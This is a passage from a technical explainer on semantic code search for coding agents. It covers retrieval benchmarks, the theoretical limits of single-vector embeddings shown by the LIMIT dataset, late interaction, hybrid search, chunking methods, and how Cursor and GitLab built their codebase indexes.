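The team then fine-tuned the Qwen3 models on 53,301 pull requests (proposed changes with written descriptions) from 628 repositories outside the SWE-bench family. Each description was a query. The chunks that the pull request edited were the correct answers, and other chunks from the same repository were hard negatives. The team used a version of the contrastive loss that allows several correct answers per query.

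This training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 20.3 to 32.8 on level 2 and from 34.4 to 50.2 on level 3. The 0.6-billion-parameter model, after the same training, beat the 8-billion-parameter model without it on both levels. But the larger model's score dropped from 71.7 to 63.0 on level 1 and from 39.8 to 24.4 on CoSQA's web-search queries.

One explanation is that the two kinds of relevance conflict because each chunk has a single vector. For level 1, the vector of a date-parsing helper should be close to "parse a date string", and for level 2 it should be close to "the dashboard shows the wrong day". Training on pull requests moves the vector towards complaints and away from descriptions.

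Another possibility is that the model lost some of its earlier ability during training. Training made three passes over the pull requests and, as far as the published recipe shows, included no comment–function pairs. Mixing some in might have preserved most of the level 1 score. The CORE-Bench team didn't try this, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

A high score on CodeSearchNet is a weak reason to choose a model for a coding agent. SweRankEmbed-Large, which was trained on GitHub issues, scores 26 points below Qwen3-Embedding-8B on level 1 but two points above it on level 2.

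### Agent Retrieval Bench: four tasks

Qin and Xie's benchmark is far smaller, with 427 samples from 25 repositories, but it covers more kinds of query. In 345 of the samples, there is at least one right file to find, and these fall into four tasks:

- **Change to tests** (106 samples): the query describes a code change, and the targets are the existing tests that programmers updated along with it.
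- **Review comment to context** (80): the query is a comment on one file, and the targets are the other files that the programmer changed in response.
- **Failure to root cause** (101): the query is the output of a failed test, and the target is the source file at fault.
- **Edit to side effects** (58): the query is a change to one file, and the targets are the other files it affects.

As in CORE-Bench, every search runs on a snapshot from before the change. The snapshots average nearly 1,300 files. The search ranks whole files, giving each file the score of its best chunk.

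Besides embedding models and BM25, Qin and Xie tested a word matcher that gives extra points for file paths and function names, and RepoMap, which uses no vectors. RepoMap ranks files by their paths, the names they define and the references between them, an approach borrowed from the coding assistant Aider. The table shows Recall@20. The middle column weights each repository equally, regardless of how many samples it supplied.

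| Method | All four tasks | All tasks, repositories weighted equally | Failure to root cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 70.3% | 61.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 63.1% | 63.4% | 50.5% |
| RepoMap | 63.3% | 46.2% | 83.7% |
| Word matcher with path bonus | 49.4% | 36.3% | 69.6% |
| Jina's 0.5-billion-parameter code model | 48.2% | 54.2% | 26.1% |
| BM25 | 44.5% | 43.2% | 49.3% |

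No method is best at every task. RepoMap is the best at tracing failures, where the Jina model is by far the worst. The Jina model has the highest mean reciprocal rank on review comments, and Qwen3-Embedding-4B is the best at finding tests.

The methods also fail on different samples, so combining them helps. Qin and Xie merged the rankings of RepoMap and Qwen3-Embedding-8B by scoring each file as the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over the two lists. On the first three tasks, this raised mean reciprocal rank from 0.230 for the best single method to 0.271. Recall@20 rose less, from 70.7% to 73.3%.

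These results somewhat overstate RepoMap's success. Its overall recall falls from 63.3% to 46.2% when the repositories count equally, because one project, the Go web framework Gin, supplies 88 of the 345 samples. In the failure task, 56 of the 101 samples come from Gin and 26 from the Python library Click, so that column mostly reflects two projects. The comparison is also a little unfair to the embedding models, because Qin and Xie ran them without the instructions that some of the models' developers recommend.

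The search also has to find the relevant passage within the file. The median target file has 515 lines, and where Qin and Xie marked the relevant passage, it typically took up less than 5% of the file.

### How often agents miss the file

Agents can recover from a poor first result by searching again, but they sometimes never open a relevant file. Qin and Xie logged three agents on the first three tasks, 287 samples in all. GPT-5.4-mini opened about three files per sample, and in 35.2% of samples none of them was relevant. OpenAI's coding agent Codex looked at about six files per sample and opened no relevant file in 27.2% of samples with GPT-5.4 and 29.3% with GPT-5.5. All three models predate GPT-6, and newer ones may be more thorough.

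In 16.7% of the samples, Qwen3-Embedding-8B had a relevant file among its first 20 results but Codex with GPT-5.4 never opened one. In 10.1%, Codex opened a relevant file but the embedding search had none in its first 20 results, and in 10.5% both failed. The embedding search had an advantage because it got 20 tries, while the agent used about six.

The misses are also less damning than they sound. The labels list the files that programmers changed, and Qin and Xie acknowledge that other useful files may have no label. The difficulty varies a great deal by task as well. In a separate run where Codex could only list directories, search for text and read files, it reached a relevant file in 91% of the failure samples, 42% of the test-finding samples and 26% of the review-comment samples. (The section on SWE-QA and colgrep compares agents with and without semantic search.)

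### From a failed test to its cause

One of the Gin samples shows why a failure log is an awkward query. To create it, Qin and Xie took the repository as it was before a pull request, added only that pull request's new tests, and ran them. The code didn't compile, and the output contained an error at line 118 of debug_test.go, which used a name, runtimeVersion, that the package didn't define. The target is debug.go, the source file that the pull request changed.

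Searching for runtimeVersion should not help, because the problem is that its definition is missing. An embedding search turns the whole log into one vector, and the log is about a test file, a package called gin and a compile error. Qin and Xie include the file path in the text they embed for each chunk, so chunks of debug_test.go match well. The code in debug.go prints debugging messages and has less in common with the log. Qin and Xie don't give the rankings for this sample, but they describe two similar ones, where the targets are response_writer.go and errors.go. RepoMap had the right file in its first 20 results both times, and both Qwen3 models missed it. Qin and Xie noticed that embedding models often ranked the visible test files, or general project files, above the source file.

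Programmers solve this in two steps. They open the test named in the log, then find and open the code it exercises. In Go, the second step is nearly automatic, because the tests for debug.go conventionally go in debug_test.go. RepoMap can use the shared name and the references between the files, and an agent can follow them. A single similarity search compares every file with the log but doesn't go on from the test to the code it exercises.

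This doesn't make structure the better guide in general. For a failure in the authentication code of Caddy, a web server, a Perplexity embedding model ranked the right file first, while RepoMap did not rank it in the top 20.

The failure on the Gin sample is also slightly artificial. In real work, the person who writes a test using a variable that isn't defined yet is usually about to define it, and knows where it belongs.

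### When the repository has no answer

Similarity search returns results even when the collection has nothing on the subject, as with the student programs and linked lists. Qin and Xie looked at a harder case, in which the repository covers the subject but doesn't contain the answer.

Qin and Xie collected 50 reports that developers had filed with a project but that its maintainers attributed to other software, an outside service or a mistake by the user. One report, filed with the Python testing tool pytest, describes a SystemError at the end of a test run on Windows with Python 3.13.0. The fault was in Python itself, so there is no pytest file to return. They added 32 artificial cases by pairing reports with the wrong repository.

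Qin and Xie tried setting a threshold, or minimum score, for BM25, the word matcher and the small Jina model. They chose the threshold on some repositories and tested it on others. A search succeeded if it returned a right file in the first 20 results, or returned nothing when the query had no right file.

With all 82 no-answer cases included, the threshold seemed to help the word matcher, whose success rate rose from 46.1% to 49.6%. But the gain came from the artificial cases. The word matcher rejected all 32 of those and only 34% of the 50 natural ones. Then Qin and Xie took out the artificial cases and set the thresholds again:

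| Method | Success, always returning results | Success with a threshold | Natural no-answer cases rejected | Answerable queries let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matcher with path bonus | 49.9% | 29.4% | 58.0% | 42.3% |
| Jina's 0.5-billion-parameter code model | 48.9% | 33.4% | 94.0% | 37.7% |
| BM25 | 46.3% | 22.0% | 98.0% | 18.8% |

All three did worse with a threshold than without. The Jina model rejected 47 of the 50 unanswerable queries, but it also rejected about 215 of the 345 answerable ones. The threshold gained 47 successes and lost roughly 108.

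Part of this loss comes from how Qin and Xie set the threshold. They maximized balanced accuracy, the average of the shares in the last two columns, which gives the 50 unanswerable queries as much weight as the 345 answerable ones. A threshold chosen to maximize successes would have been much lower and done less damage, but it couldn't have helped much, because the scores hardly separate answerable queries from unanswerable ones. Balanced accuracy was 50.2% for the word matcher, about the same as chance, and 65.8% for the Jina model. Nobody has published this test for the larger Qwen3 models, which may separate the two groups better.

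A plausible but irrelevant result is hard to reject because it can score high by matching the query's subject. The pytest report names pytest, its version and its command-line options, and the pytest repository has a lot of code about all three, so the best match is on the right subject. Many answerable queries, like the Gin failure, have low scores because the right file doesn't resemble the query. A threshold high enough to reject the results for the pytest report would also reject the results for many of those queries.

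Scores also aren't comparable between queries. The contrastive loss only compares candidates for the same query. If all three similarities in the previous section's worked example were 0.3 lower, each exponential would shrink by the same factor and the loss would still be 0.13. Training therefore does little to make a score of 0.6 mean the same thing for every query. Every training query also has a correct answer, so the model is never trained on queries where nothing matches. BM25 scores aren't comparable between queries either, for a simpler reason. A long failure log can produce higher scores than a one-line review comment, whatever the files contain.

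A language model that reads the results is more likely than a threshold to detect the problem. The pytest report links to a similar report in Python's own repository, and its writer wonders whether Python is to blame. A person reading that would look there first, but the search processes it only as more text about Python. Qin and Xie didn't test whether a model reading the report and the search results would decline to answer.

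### From the right file to a correct patch

Neither benchmark shows that better retrieval leads to more correct patches. The CORE-Bench team tested its labels with an agent but never gave an agent the results of the embedding models. Qin and Xie say they didn't measure patch success. Their closest test was a 45-sample pilot in which Codex, running GPT-5.5, started with some files in its context and had to choose the relevant ones. It couldn't edit or run anything.

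With no starting files, Codex reached a relevant file in 51% of the samples. The figure rose to 76% with files from Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 80% with files from the word matcher. But it also rose to 73% with random irrelevant files, so most of the gain came from having any files at all. Codex made more than twice as many tool calls with the random files as with none, and perhaps the extra searching explains the gain. With only one run per case, differences of a few points between the methods mean little.

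Other experiments suggest that finding the right code matters but is often not enough. *SWE-Explore*, a benchmark of 848 issues, takes its labels from the code that agents consulted in successful attempts, and its search scores track repair success closely. Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, removed the need to search by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 code from the files that the real fix had changed. On 70 issues that each required edits to at least two files, the model solved 27% in a single attempt when given whole files and 36% when given only the parts it had to edit. It couldn't run tests or read further, and an agent that can would do better. When Sam-Bodden repeated one set of runs with identical settings, about 9% of the outcomes changed, so small differences on such benchmarks may be noise.

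*ContextBench* (2026), in which experts marked the code needed for each task, shows that an agent can retrieve code less accurately and still fix more issues. Among agents that all used GPT-5, the simplest, mini-SWE-agent, had the best balance of finding relevant files and avoiding irrelevant ones, with an F1 score of 0.63, and fixed 47.2% of the issues. Prometheus scored 0.40 because it opened many irrelevant files, but it fixed 51.2%. Agents also often opened the right code and then didn't use it in the patch.

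*JevCoder* (2026), the most direct test among these studies, compared a repair model given recommendations with the same model working unaided. Recommending files saved about 354,000 tokens per task but left the number of solved issues about the same. Recommending specific snippets raised the repair rate by 3.9 percentage points. This fits Qin and Xie's finding that usually only a small fraction of a file is useful.

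All of this evidence comes from public projects, many of them famous. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes an experiment that changed how the code in SWE-bench Verified looks without changing what it does. The agents' success rates then fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and over 80% of their extra steps went into exploring the repository and finding the right place. Levels 2 and 3 of CORE-Bench draw on the same family of repositories, and embedding models have also trained on public GitHub code. These models could well score lower on a company's private code, which isn't in their training data.

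## LIMIT: what a single vector per passage cannot represent

An embedding model gives every chunk a vector of the same size, however much the chunk contains. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves that this restricts which groups of documents a search can return together. The paper, from Google DeepMind and Johns Hopkins University, also introduces LIMIT, a dataset of very easy questions on which leading embedding models of 2025 scored close to zero. The proof is correct, but research published in 2026 suggests that it explains little of the models' failure on LIMIT.

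### The dimension theorem

Four documents with two numbers per vector are enough to show the restriction. Suppose the documents sit on a circle at north, east, south and west. A query is also a direction on the circle, and the search returns the documents closest to it, so the top two are always neighbours, such as north and east, and never north and south. With three numbers per vector, a query can return any pair, because the documents can sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, where a query pointing at the middle of an edge returns the two documents at its ends.

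The theorem covers any number of documents. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents out of n, some query should return exactly that set. Suppose also that every document in the set must score at least 2g higher than every document outside it, so that small errors don't change the result. If all vectors have length 1, then

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/g)

Here d is the dimension of each vector (how many numbers it contains), and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The margin g is half the required gap in scores.

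The proof counts how many query vectors fit into the space:

1. Take two different sets, A and B, and the query vectors u and w that return them. Pick a document a that is only in A and a document b that is only in B.
2. The query u scores a at least 2g above b, and w scores b at least 2g above a. Adding these two facts gives (u − w) · (a − b) ≥ 4g.
3. Since a and b have length 1, a − b has length at most 2. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so u − w has length at least 2g.
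4. Balls of radius g around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + g.
5. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of its radius, so at most ((1 + g)/g)^d small balls fit. There is one ball for each set, so C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/g)^d, and taking logarithms gives the theorem.

For a million documents, the top 10 results and a margin of 0.1, C(n, k) is about 2.8 × 10⁵³. Dividing its natural logarithm, 123.05, by log(1 + 1/0.1) = log 11 ≈ 2.398 gives 51.3, so the vectors need at least 52 dimensions.

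This is a weak lower bound. Current models use between several hundred and 4,096 dimensions, and the theorem shows only that 51 are too few, not that 52 are enough.

### How many dimensions are enough

Very few dimensions are enough if relevant documents don't have to outscore the others by a minimum gap. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applies an older mathematical result to show that if no query has more than k relevant documents, 2k + 1 dimensions can separate them from all the others, whatever the size of the collection. For example, with at most two relevant documents per query, five dimensions are enough.

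Suppose the documents are numbered and document j has the vector (1, j, j², j³, j⁴). A query vector is then a list of five coefficients, and its dot product with document j's vector is the value at j of the polynomial with those coefficients. The polynomial −(x − 2.5)(x − 3.5)(x − 6.5)(x − 7.5) is positive at 3 and 7 and negative at every other whole number, so a query vector made of its coefficients returns documents 3 and 7.

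This construction is unusable in a real index because the scores are too close together once the vectors have length 1. For a million documents, the margin guaranteed for such a construction in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) is below 10⁻²⁵. *R2k is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar dimension count and notes that limited numerical precision may make it unachievable in practice.

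The gap can't be arbitrarily large either. If all document vectors are at right angles to each other, a query pointing at the middle of k of them scores 1/√k with each of those and 0 with the rest. Wang and colleagues show that in a large collection no arrangement does noticeably better for all sets of k. For the top 100, the gap is therefore at most about 0.1. Weller and colleagues assume a gap of 0.2 when they list 425 dimensions for the top 100 of a million documents and 3,296 for the top 1,000, which is close to what current models use. A gap of 0.2 is impossible for sets that large in any number of dimensions.

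Bangachev and colleagues proved that a number of dimensions proportional to k log n is enough to get close to the largest possible margin. Squaring the number of documents, n, only doubles this number.

### The free-embedding experiment

Weller and colleagues also tested the limit experimentally. They optimized the document and query vectors directly on the test data, without a neural network. They considered this the best case, since a real model has to compute its vectors from text. For each number of dimensions, they created one query for every pair of documents, trained the vectors with a contrastive loss, and added documents until training could no longer make every query retrieve its pair.

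With 10 dimensions the method handled up to about 36 documents, with 20 about 120, and with 45, the largest size tested, about 626. A cubic curve fits these points closely. Extending it gives a breaking point of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and about 250 million for 4,096. Even the smaller of these extrapolations is for more than 20 times the largest number of dimensions tested.

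The curve also depends on the loss. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which treats each query–document pair as a separate yes-or-no question. It needed close to five dimensions for pairs of documents, almost no matter how many documents there were, and produced larger margins. So the 4 million figure is what one training method achieved, and vectors of that size can handle far more documents. The figure may still matter in practice, because text embedding developers mostly use contrastive losses.

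### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues built LIMIT to test real models on many combinations at once. Each of its 50,000 documents is a short text listing nearly 50 things an invented person likes, such as Hawaiian pizza or sports cars. Each of the 1,000 queries has the form "Who likes X?", and exactly two people like X. The answers all come from the same 46 people. Weller and colleagues chose 46 because that many people form 1,035 pairs, so each query can have a different pair as its answer and nearly every pair is used. A smaller version contains only those 46 documents.

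| Method | Recall@10, 50,000 documents | Recall@100, 50,000 documents | Recall@2, 46 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 90.4% | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 34.6% | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| Promptriever | 6.8% | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GritLM-7B | 4.1% | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Gemini Embedding | 3.5% | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 1.8% | 4.8% | 19.0% |

The last four rows show ordinary embedding models with 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which did very well at matching descriptions with code, performs worst of them here.

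Weller and colleagues attribute the failure to dimension, partly because scores rose as they kept more of each vector. Promptriever's Recall@100 was 1.8% with the first 256 numbers and 18.9% with all 4,096. But Promptriever scored 8.7% with only 768 numbers, well above Qwen3-Embedding-8B with 4,096, so training matters at least as much.

LIMIT also provably needs far fewer than 4,096 dimensions. The dataset uses 1,850 items, and S and colleagues note that one dimension per item suffices. Each person's vector has the same positive number in the dimensions of the things they like and zeros elsewhere. The query "Who likes quokkas?" has a 1 in the quokka dimension only. With 48 likes per person, the two people who like quokkas score 1/√48, about 0.14, and everyone else scores 0. This is a crude text search written as vectors, which is why BM25 does so well.

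### Why the models fail

If the vectors have enough capacity, the models must be using it badly. Weller and colleagues tested whether the models scored poorly because LIMIT's long lists of unrelated likes were unfamiliar to them. Training a model on similar data with different items raised Recall@10 to only 2.8%, while training on the test queries themselves raised it to nearly 100%. They concluded that unfamiliarity was not the problem.

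S and colleagues got a much larger gain in Recall@10, from about 1% to 40%, by training Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on some of LIMIT's queries and testing it on the others. Some of this gain is probably a shortcut, because the model apparently learned which people are ever answers. The answers to the training and test queries come from the same 46 people, and after training, the first 50 results always contained both right ones. Picking ten of the 46 at random would give a Recall@10 of 22%. Training on queries that name two items worked better, reaching 57%. The first 50 results then missed some of the right people, so the model hadn't just learned the list.

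The training also reduced the model's Recall@100 on MS MARCO, a large set of web search questions, from 63% to 38%. A model with one vector per token lost only one point on MS MARCO and learned LIMIT almost perfectly.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026), Wikum, Mishra and colleagues measured how much of the failure is geometric on 20 datasets, most of them more realistic than LIMIT. They kept each model's document vectors fixed and used the known answers to search for the best query vector for each test query. These vectors reached at least 95% recall on nearly all the datasets, even with DistilBERT, a small model with 768 dimensions. The models' own query vectors rarely reached 50% and were often below 25%.

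Fine-tuning helped the models with the training queries, but little of that carried over to new ones. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that take reasoning to match with documents, Qwen3-Embedding-4B averaged 98% recall on training queries and 25% on new ones. On LIMIT, its recall was 100% on training queries and 6.8% on new ones, where guessing among the 46 people would give 4.3%.

The 95% ceiling slightly overstates what a model could achieve, because the search for the ideal query vectors used the correct answers. With thousands of dimensions and a handful of right documents, a suitable query vector nearly always exists, but there may be no model that can find it from the wording of the question. Wikum and colleagues prove that this can happen by constructing a task where a small network could compute perfect query vectors, but any learner with access only to averages over its training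 data would need exponentially many averages to beat chance. They acknowledge that the task is contrived.

### Late interaction

One way around the bottleneck is to keep a vector for every token, so that each item in a list keeps its own. This design is called late interaction, because the query and the document meet only when the program compares their token vectors. The best-known model of this kind is ColBERT. Its score, MaxSim, finds the best match in the chunk for each query token and adds up the results:

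score(Q, D) = sum over query tokens q of ( max over chunk tokens p of q · p )

Suppose the query is "refund email", where "refund" has the vector (1, 0, 0) and "email" has the vector (0, 1, 0). Chunk A has ten tokens. One matches "refund" exactly, one matches "email" exactly, and the other eight are logging code with the vector (0, 0, 1). Chunk B has ten tokens about invoices, all with the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8).

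- Chunk A: the best match for "refund" is 1 and the best match for "email" is 1, so the score is 2.
- Chunk B: the best match for "refund" is 0.6 and the best match for "email" is 0, so the score is 0.6.

If we average the token vectors into one vector per chunk and use cosine similarity, chunk A scores 0.17 and chunk B scores 0.42, because the logging code outweighs the two tokens that matter. Real embedding models use more sophisticated methods than averaging, but they also have to fit each chunk into one vector.

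GTE-ModernColBERT's score on LIMIT was far from perfect, mainly, it seems, because many items share tokens, as "apple pie" and "apple slices" do. When S and colleagues replaced the items with dissimilar single-token words, its Recall@2 rose from 27% to 97%, while the ordinary embedding model's Recall@10 was still only 3%. Later methods do better on the original dataset. *No More K-means* (2026) describes a late-interaction method with compressed vectors that reaches 78.6% Recall@5, while the ordinary embedding models in the same test stay below 5%.

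It is harder to tell whether late interaction has an advantage that training can't remove. The best evidence is *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), which studies queries with several requirements that can each be met in several ways, such as a jacket that is waterproof or windproof and also red or blue. It proves that, to rank the results correctly, a single vector must grow exponentially in size with the number of requirements, while a set of vectors must grow only polynomially. The proof has no direct practical use, since its construction needs vectors of some 770 million numbers for just two requirements. The paper also introduces ANDOR, a benchmark of such queries over 50,000 products. Late-interaction models found 2 to 10 times as many correct products as single-vector models, and about twice as many after both had trained on the task. The gap remained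 even for Jina Embeddings v4, which produces both kinds of embedding from the same network.

Late interaction needs more storage and computation. GTE-ModernColBERT stores 128 numbers per token, so a chunk of 400 tokens takes 51,200 numbers, over 12 times as many as the longest Qwen3 vector. A million such chunks take about 200 gigabytes before compression. MaxSim is also slower than a cosine, although *LEMUR* (2026) describes a way to convert the search to a single-vector one, which makes it about ten times faster than earlier late-interaction methods. *NeoMME* (2026) cautions that the mathematical constructions and synthetic benchmarks don't prove that late interaction is better on every task. colgrep, a tool for coding agents, uses late interaction.

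### Rerankers

A reranker reads the query and the passage together, so it doesn't have to fit the passage into a single vector. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and 1,000 queries in one prompt, and it answered every query correctly. The best embedding model found 54% of the relevant documents on the same task.

In a large collection, though, the shortlist still comes from a faster search. On the full LIMIT dataset, a perfect reranker given the first 100 results from Qwen3-Embedding-8B could return at most 4.8% of the right people. With BM25's first 100 results, the maximum would be 93.6%.

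In a coding assistant, the language model that writes the answer also acts as a kind of reranker. If a developer retrieves 30 chunks instead of 5, the model can ignore the irrelevant ones, though the prompt is longer.

### Hybrid search

BM25 beats every embedding model on LIMIT only because the queries repeat the documents' words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by about 90%, to below the scores of most of the embedding models. Qwen3-Embedding-8B's score fell by 39%.

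Hybrid search runs both text search and semantic search and merges the results, often with Qin and Xie's formula, which sums 1/(60 + rank) over the two lists. The formula avoids comparing BM25 scores with cosine similarities, which are on different scales. But it sometimes favors agreement between the lists too much. A chunk that text search ranks first and semantic search doesn't return gets 1/61, or 0.016. A chunk that both rank 40th gets 2/100, or 0.020, and ranks higher in the merged list. This is a poor result if the developer pasted in an exact function name.

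Giving the top results of both searches to a reranker avoids this, because the reranker scores each chunk by its text and not by its position in the lists. Reranking adds time to each query, but the delay hardly matters for a coding assistant that then spends many seconds writing an answer.

### Asking for several functions at once

Programmers often need several pieces of code together. VentureBeat, reporting on LIMIT, gives an example in which the documents are pull requests and the queries are code changes. Almost any two pull requests are probably both relevant to some code change, and a single-vector search would struggle to return the pair.

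The theorem is unlikely to make a code search fail. The bug reports and feature requests in CORE-Bench have about ten relevant chunks each, and the bound for the top 10 of 100,000 chunks is only 42 dimensions. The limit on the score gap matters more when a task needs a lot of surrounding code. For the Django request with 58 relevant chunks, the largest gap that every set of that size could have is about 0.13, and for the grpc-go request with 121 it is 0.09. These figures are pessimistic because programmers never need every combination of chunks. The chunks they need together are often related, so their vectors can be close together.

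A short function is also easier to embed than a person in LIMIT, because the function usually does one thing. A file with 40 unrelated helper functions is much more like a list of 48 likes, which is a good reason to embed functions separately.

A single vector has trouble with a question such as "Where do we validate coupons, and where do we send the refund email?" because it has to represent both halves. The top results may be chunks that are vaguely about orders. A coding agent can avoid this by searching for each half separately. Questions that combine conditions on the same function are harder, such as "Which handlers take a file name from the request and open it without checking it?" Each condition alone may match hundreds of functions, so something has to read the candidates to find the ones that meet both. ANDOR suggests that late interaction would help here, but neither ANDOR nor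 LIMIT contains any code.

Many failures in code search are unrelated to the geometric limits of using a single vector per passage. Fine-tuning on pull requests raised Qwen3-Embedding-8B's score on CORE-Bench's bug reports and feature requests by more than half, with the same number of dimensions.

When a search keeps finding only one of several relevant documents, the cause may be the geometric limit or a model that embeds the query badly. VentureBeat calls this symptom a clear sign of the limit, but the results of Wikum and colleagues make that doubtful. A developer can learn more by searching for each missing function separately. If the separate searches find them, the combined question needed more than one vector could represent. If they don't, the model probably hasn't learned to connect the question with that code, and text search or a model trained on similar code is more likely to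 help than longer vectors.

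## Cursor: building a codebase index and measuring its effect

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in coding agent. Until the summer of 2026, it computed embeddings for the projects its users opened, so that the agent could search by meaning as well as with grep. Its developers explained how they built and updated this index and published measurements of how much it helped. They then dropped it, and on 8 July 2026 semantic search disappeared from the list of the agent's capabilities, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation.

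Cursor has not published some parts of its design, so several details below come from GitLab, a code repository host that has built a similar search and publishes its design documents.

### Cutting files into chunks

Cursor cut files into functions, classes and other logical blocks, according to the copy of its documentation that Tech Dev Notes (2026) saved in June. To do this, a program parses each file into a syntax tree, where a class is a node and its methods are nodes beneath it. Cutting files into fixed-size pieces is simpler because it needs no parser and works for any language.

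Suppose a file has 4,400 characters, not counting spaces: 200 of imports, 100 of constants, a 600-character function, and a class with four methods of 900, 1,000, 800 and 800 characters. Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?*, compared four ways to cut such a file. With a limit of 2,000 characters per chunk, they work like this:

- Function chunking makes one chunk of each function or method, so five chunks here, and drops the imports and constants.
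- Declaration chunking keeps the class header, its fields and the first line of each method, and drops the method bodies.
- A sliding window cuts after every 2,000 characters or so, with 15 lines of overlap between neighbours. The first cut falls inside the second method.
- cAST, a method from 2025, joins neighbouring nodes of the syntax tree until a chunk is full, and opens up any node that is too big. The imports, constants and function become one chunk of 900 characters. The class doesn't fit, so its methods go into two chunks of 1,900 and 1,600.

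Wu and colleagues tested these methods on code completion. A program used the code around the cursor as the query to retrieve up to ten chunks from other files, and a language model then wrote the missing line or function call. They tried 864 combinations of chunking method, search method, language model, chunk size and prompt length. The table shows the share of completions that matched the original code exactly. RepoEval and CrossCodeEval are sets of completion tasks from public Python projects.

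| Chunking | RepoEval, function calls | RepoEval, lines | CrossCodeEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 34.1% | 43.8% | 9.1% |
| Function | 42.3% | 51.3% | 24.2% |
| Declaration | 45.9% | 54.8% | 27.7% |
| cAST | 45.9% | 56.5% | 28.2% |
| Sliding window | 46.2% | 56.9% | 28.4% |

Function chunks did worst with every search method and every language model, even though CodeSearchNet and many later benchmarks use them. Wu and colleagues say this is because function chunks leave out the code between functions, and because most functions are short, so ten of them often don't fill the space available in the prompt. The shortness of functions explains only part of the gap, which persisted when the prompt allowed just 2,048 tokens of retrieved code, a limit that ten functions did fill.

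The choice among the other three hardly matters. Wu and colleagues note that the original cAST study compared cAST only with sliding windows, using one search method and one language model. When they tested it more broadly, cAST was slightly behind sliding windows in Python and about one point ahead in Java. The amount of retrieved code mattered more. Raising the limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens added up to 4.2 points, while changing the search method moved the RepoEval scores by at most 1.1 points.

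These results may not carry over to an agent that answers questions. To complete a line, a model often needs only a function's signature or an example of its use, which is probably why declaration chunks do well without method bodies. But answering a developer's question about how refunds work requires those bodies. The language models were also small, with 6 to 9 billion parameters.

GitLab's documents differ somewhat on how it splits code. *Semantic Code Search* describes splitting at function and class definitions, or at line breaks when the parser finds no definitions. *Chunking* gives the default as 1,000-byte pieces, cut without regard to structure. An administrator can choose a structure-aware method when first setting up the embedding model but can't change it later, because new boundaries would mean embedding everything again.

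### Training on agent sessions

In *Improving agent with semantic search*, Heule, Jia and Jain say they trained Cursor's own embedding model on records of agents at work. An agent typically runs several searches and opens some useless files before it finds the right code. The record shows what a better search would have returned at the start.

For example, an agent might get the task "customers receive the refund email twice". It searches for "refund email", reads the email template and the refund page, and finally finds that a retry function in the job queue resends every message after a timeout. The retry function doesn't mention refunds or email, so a model wouldn't have learned from comments on it to connect it with this complaint.

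Heule and colleagues gave such records to a language model, which ranked the pieces of code by how much they would have helped at each step. They then trained the embedding model so that its similarity scores followed those rankings. In the example, the retry function would rank high for the first search.

The pull requests that the CORE-Bench team trained on provide a similar signal, but only for code that programmers changed. An agent's record can also show which code was useful to read. However, it probably can't show the usefulness of code that the agent never opened, and Qin and Xie found that agents often miss relevant files altogether. A model trained on these records might learn to miss the same kinds of files.

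Heule and colleagues compared an agent that has semantic search with one that doesn't. They didn't compare their embedding model with an ordinary one such as Qwen3-Embedding, so nobody outside the company knows how much the special training added.

### How much space the vectors take

A vector of 1,024 four-byte numbers takes 4,096 bytes, so the vectors for a million chunks take about 4.1 gigabytes. If the chunks are 1,000 bytes long, as in GitLab's default, the code itself takes one gigabyte, and the vectors alone take about four times as much.

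GitLab planned to index every eligible project on its public site and estimated that this would take 39 to 118 terabytes. In Artiaga, *Add Semantic Code Search design docs*, the vector index accounts for 22% of the space that GitLab's own main project used, and raw documents account for 74.5%. GitLab calculated that deleting the code text would save only about 4%, so the raw documents can't be mostly code. The database, Elasticsearch, probably also keeps each document as received, with the 768 numbers of its vector written out in digits. A number such as −0.01234567 takes about three times as much space in digits as in four bytes, which fits the percentages well.

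GitLab postponed rounding each number to a single byte, partly because it might make the search worse. If the explanation above is right, rounding the vector index alone would have saved only about a sixth of the total. Instead, GitLab now indexes a project the first time someone searches it, so projects that nobody searches take no space.

Cursor kept its vectors in a database hosted by turbopuffer, which reports storing more than a trillion vectors for Cursor in over 80 million collections. Each collection covers one copy of a codebase and holds about 12,500 vectors on average. The database keeps active collections in fast memory and moves idle ones to cheap storage, which turbopuffer says cut Cursor's costs by 95%. Cursor also deleted any index unused for six weeks. According to the security page that Willison (2025) quotes, Cursor stored a disguised file path and a range of line numbers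 with each vector, but no readable copy of the code.

### Searching a graph instead of every vector

The simplest way to find the nearest vectors is to compare the query with every vector in the collection. This is exact, but the work grows in proportion to the collection's size. Many vector databases use an approximate method instead, most commonly HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which links each vector to some of its near neighbours and finds results by following the links.

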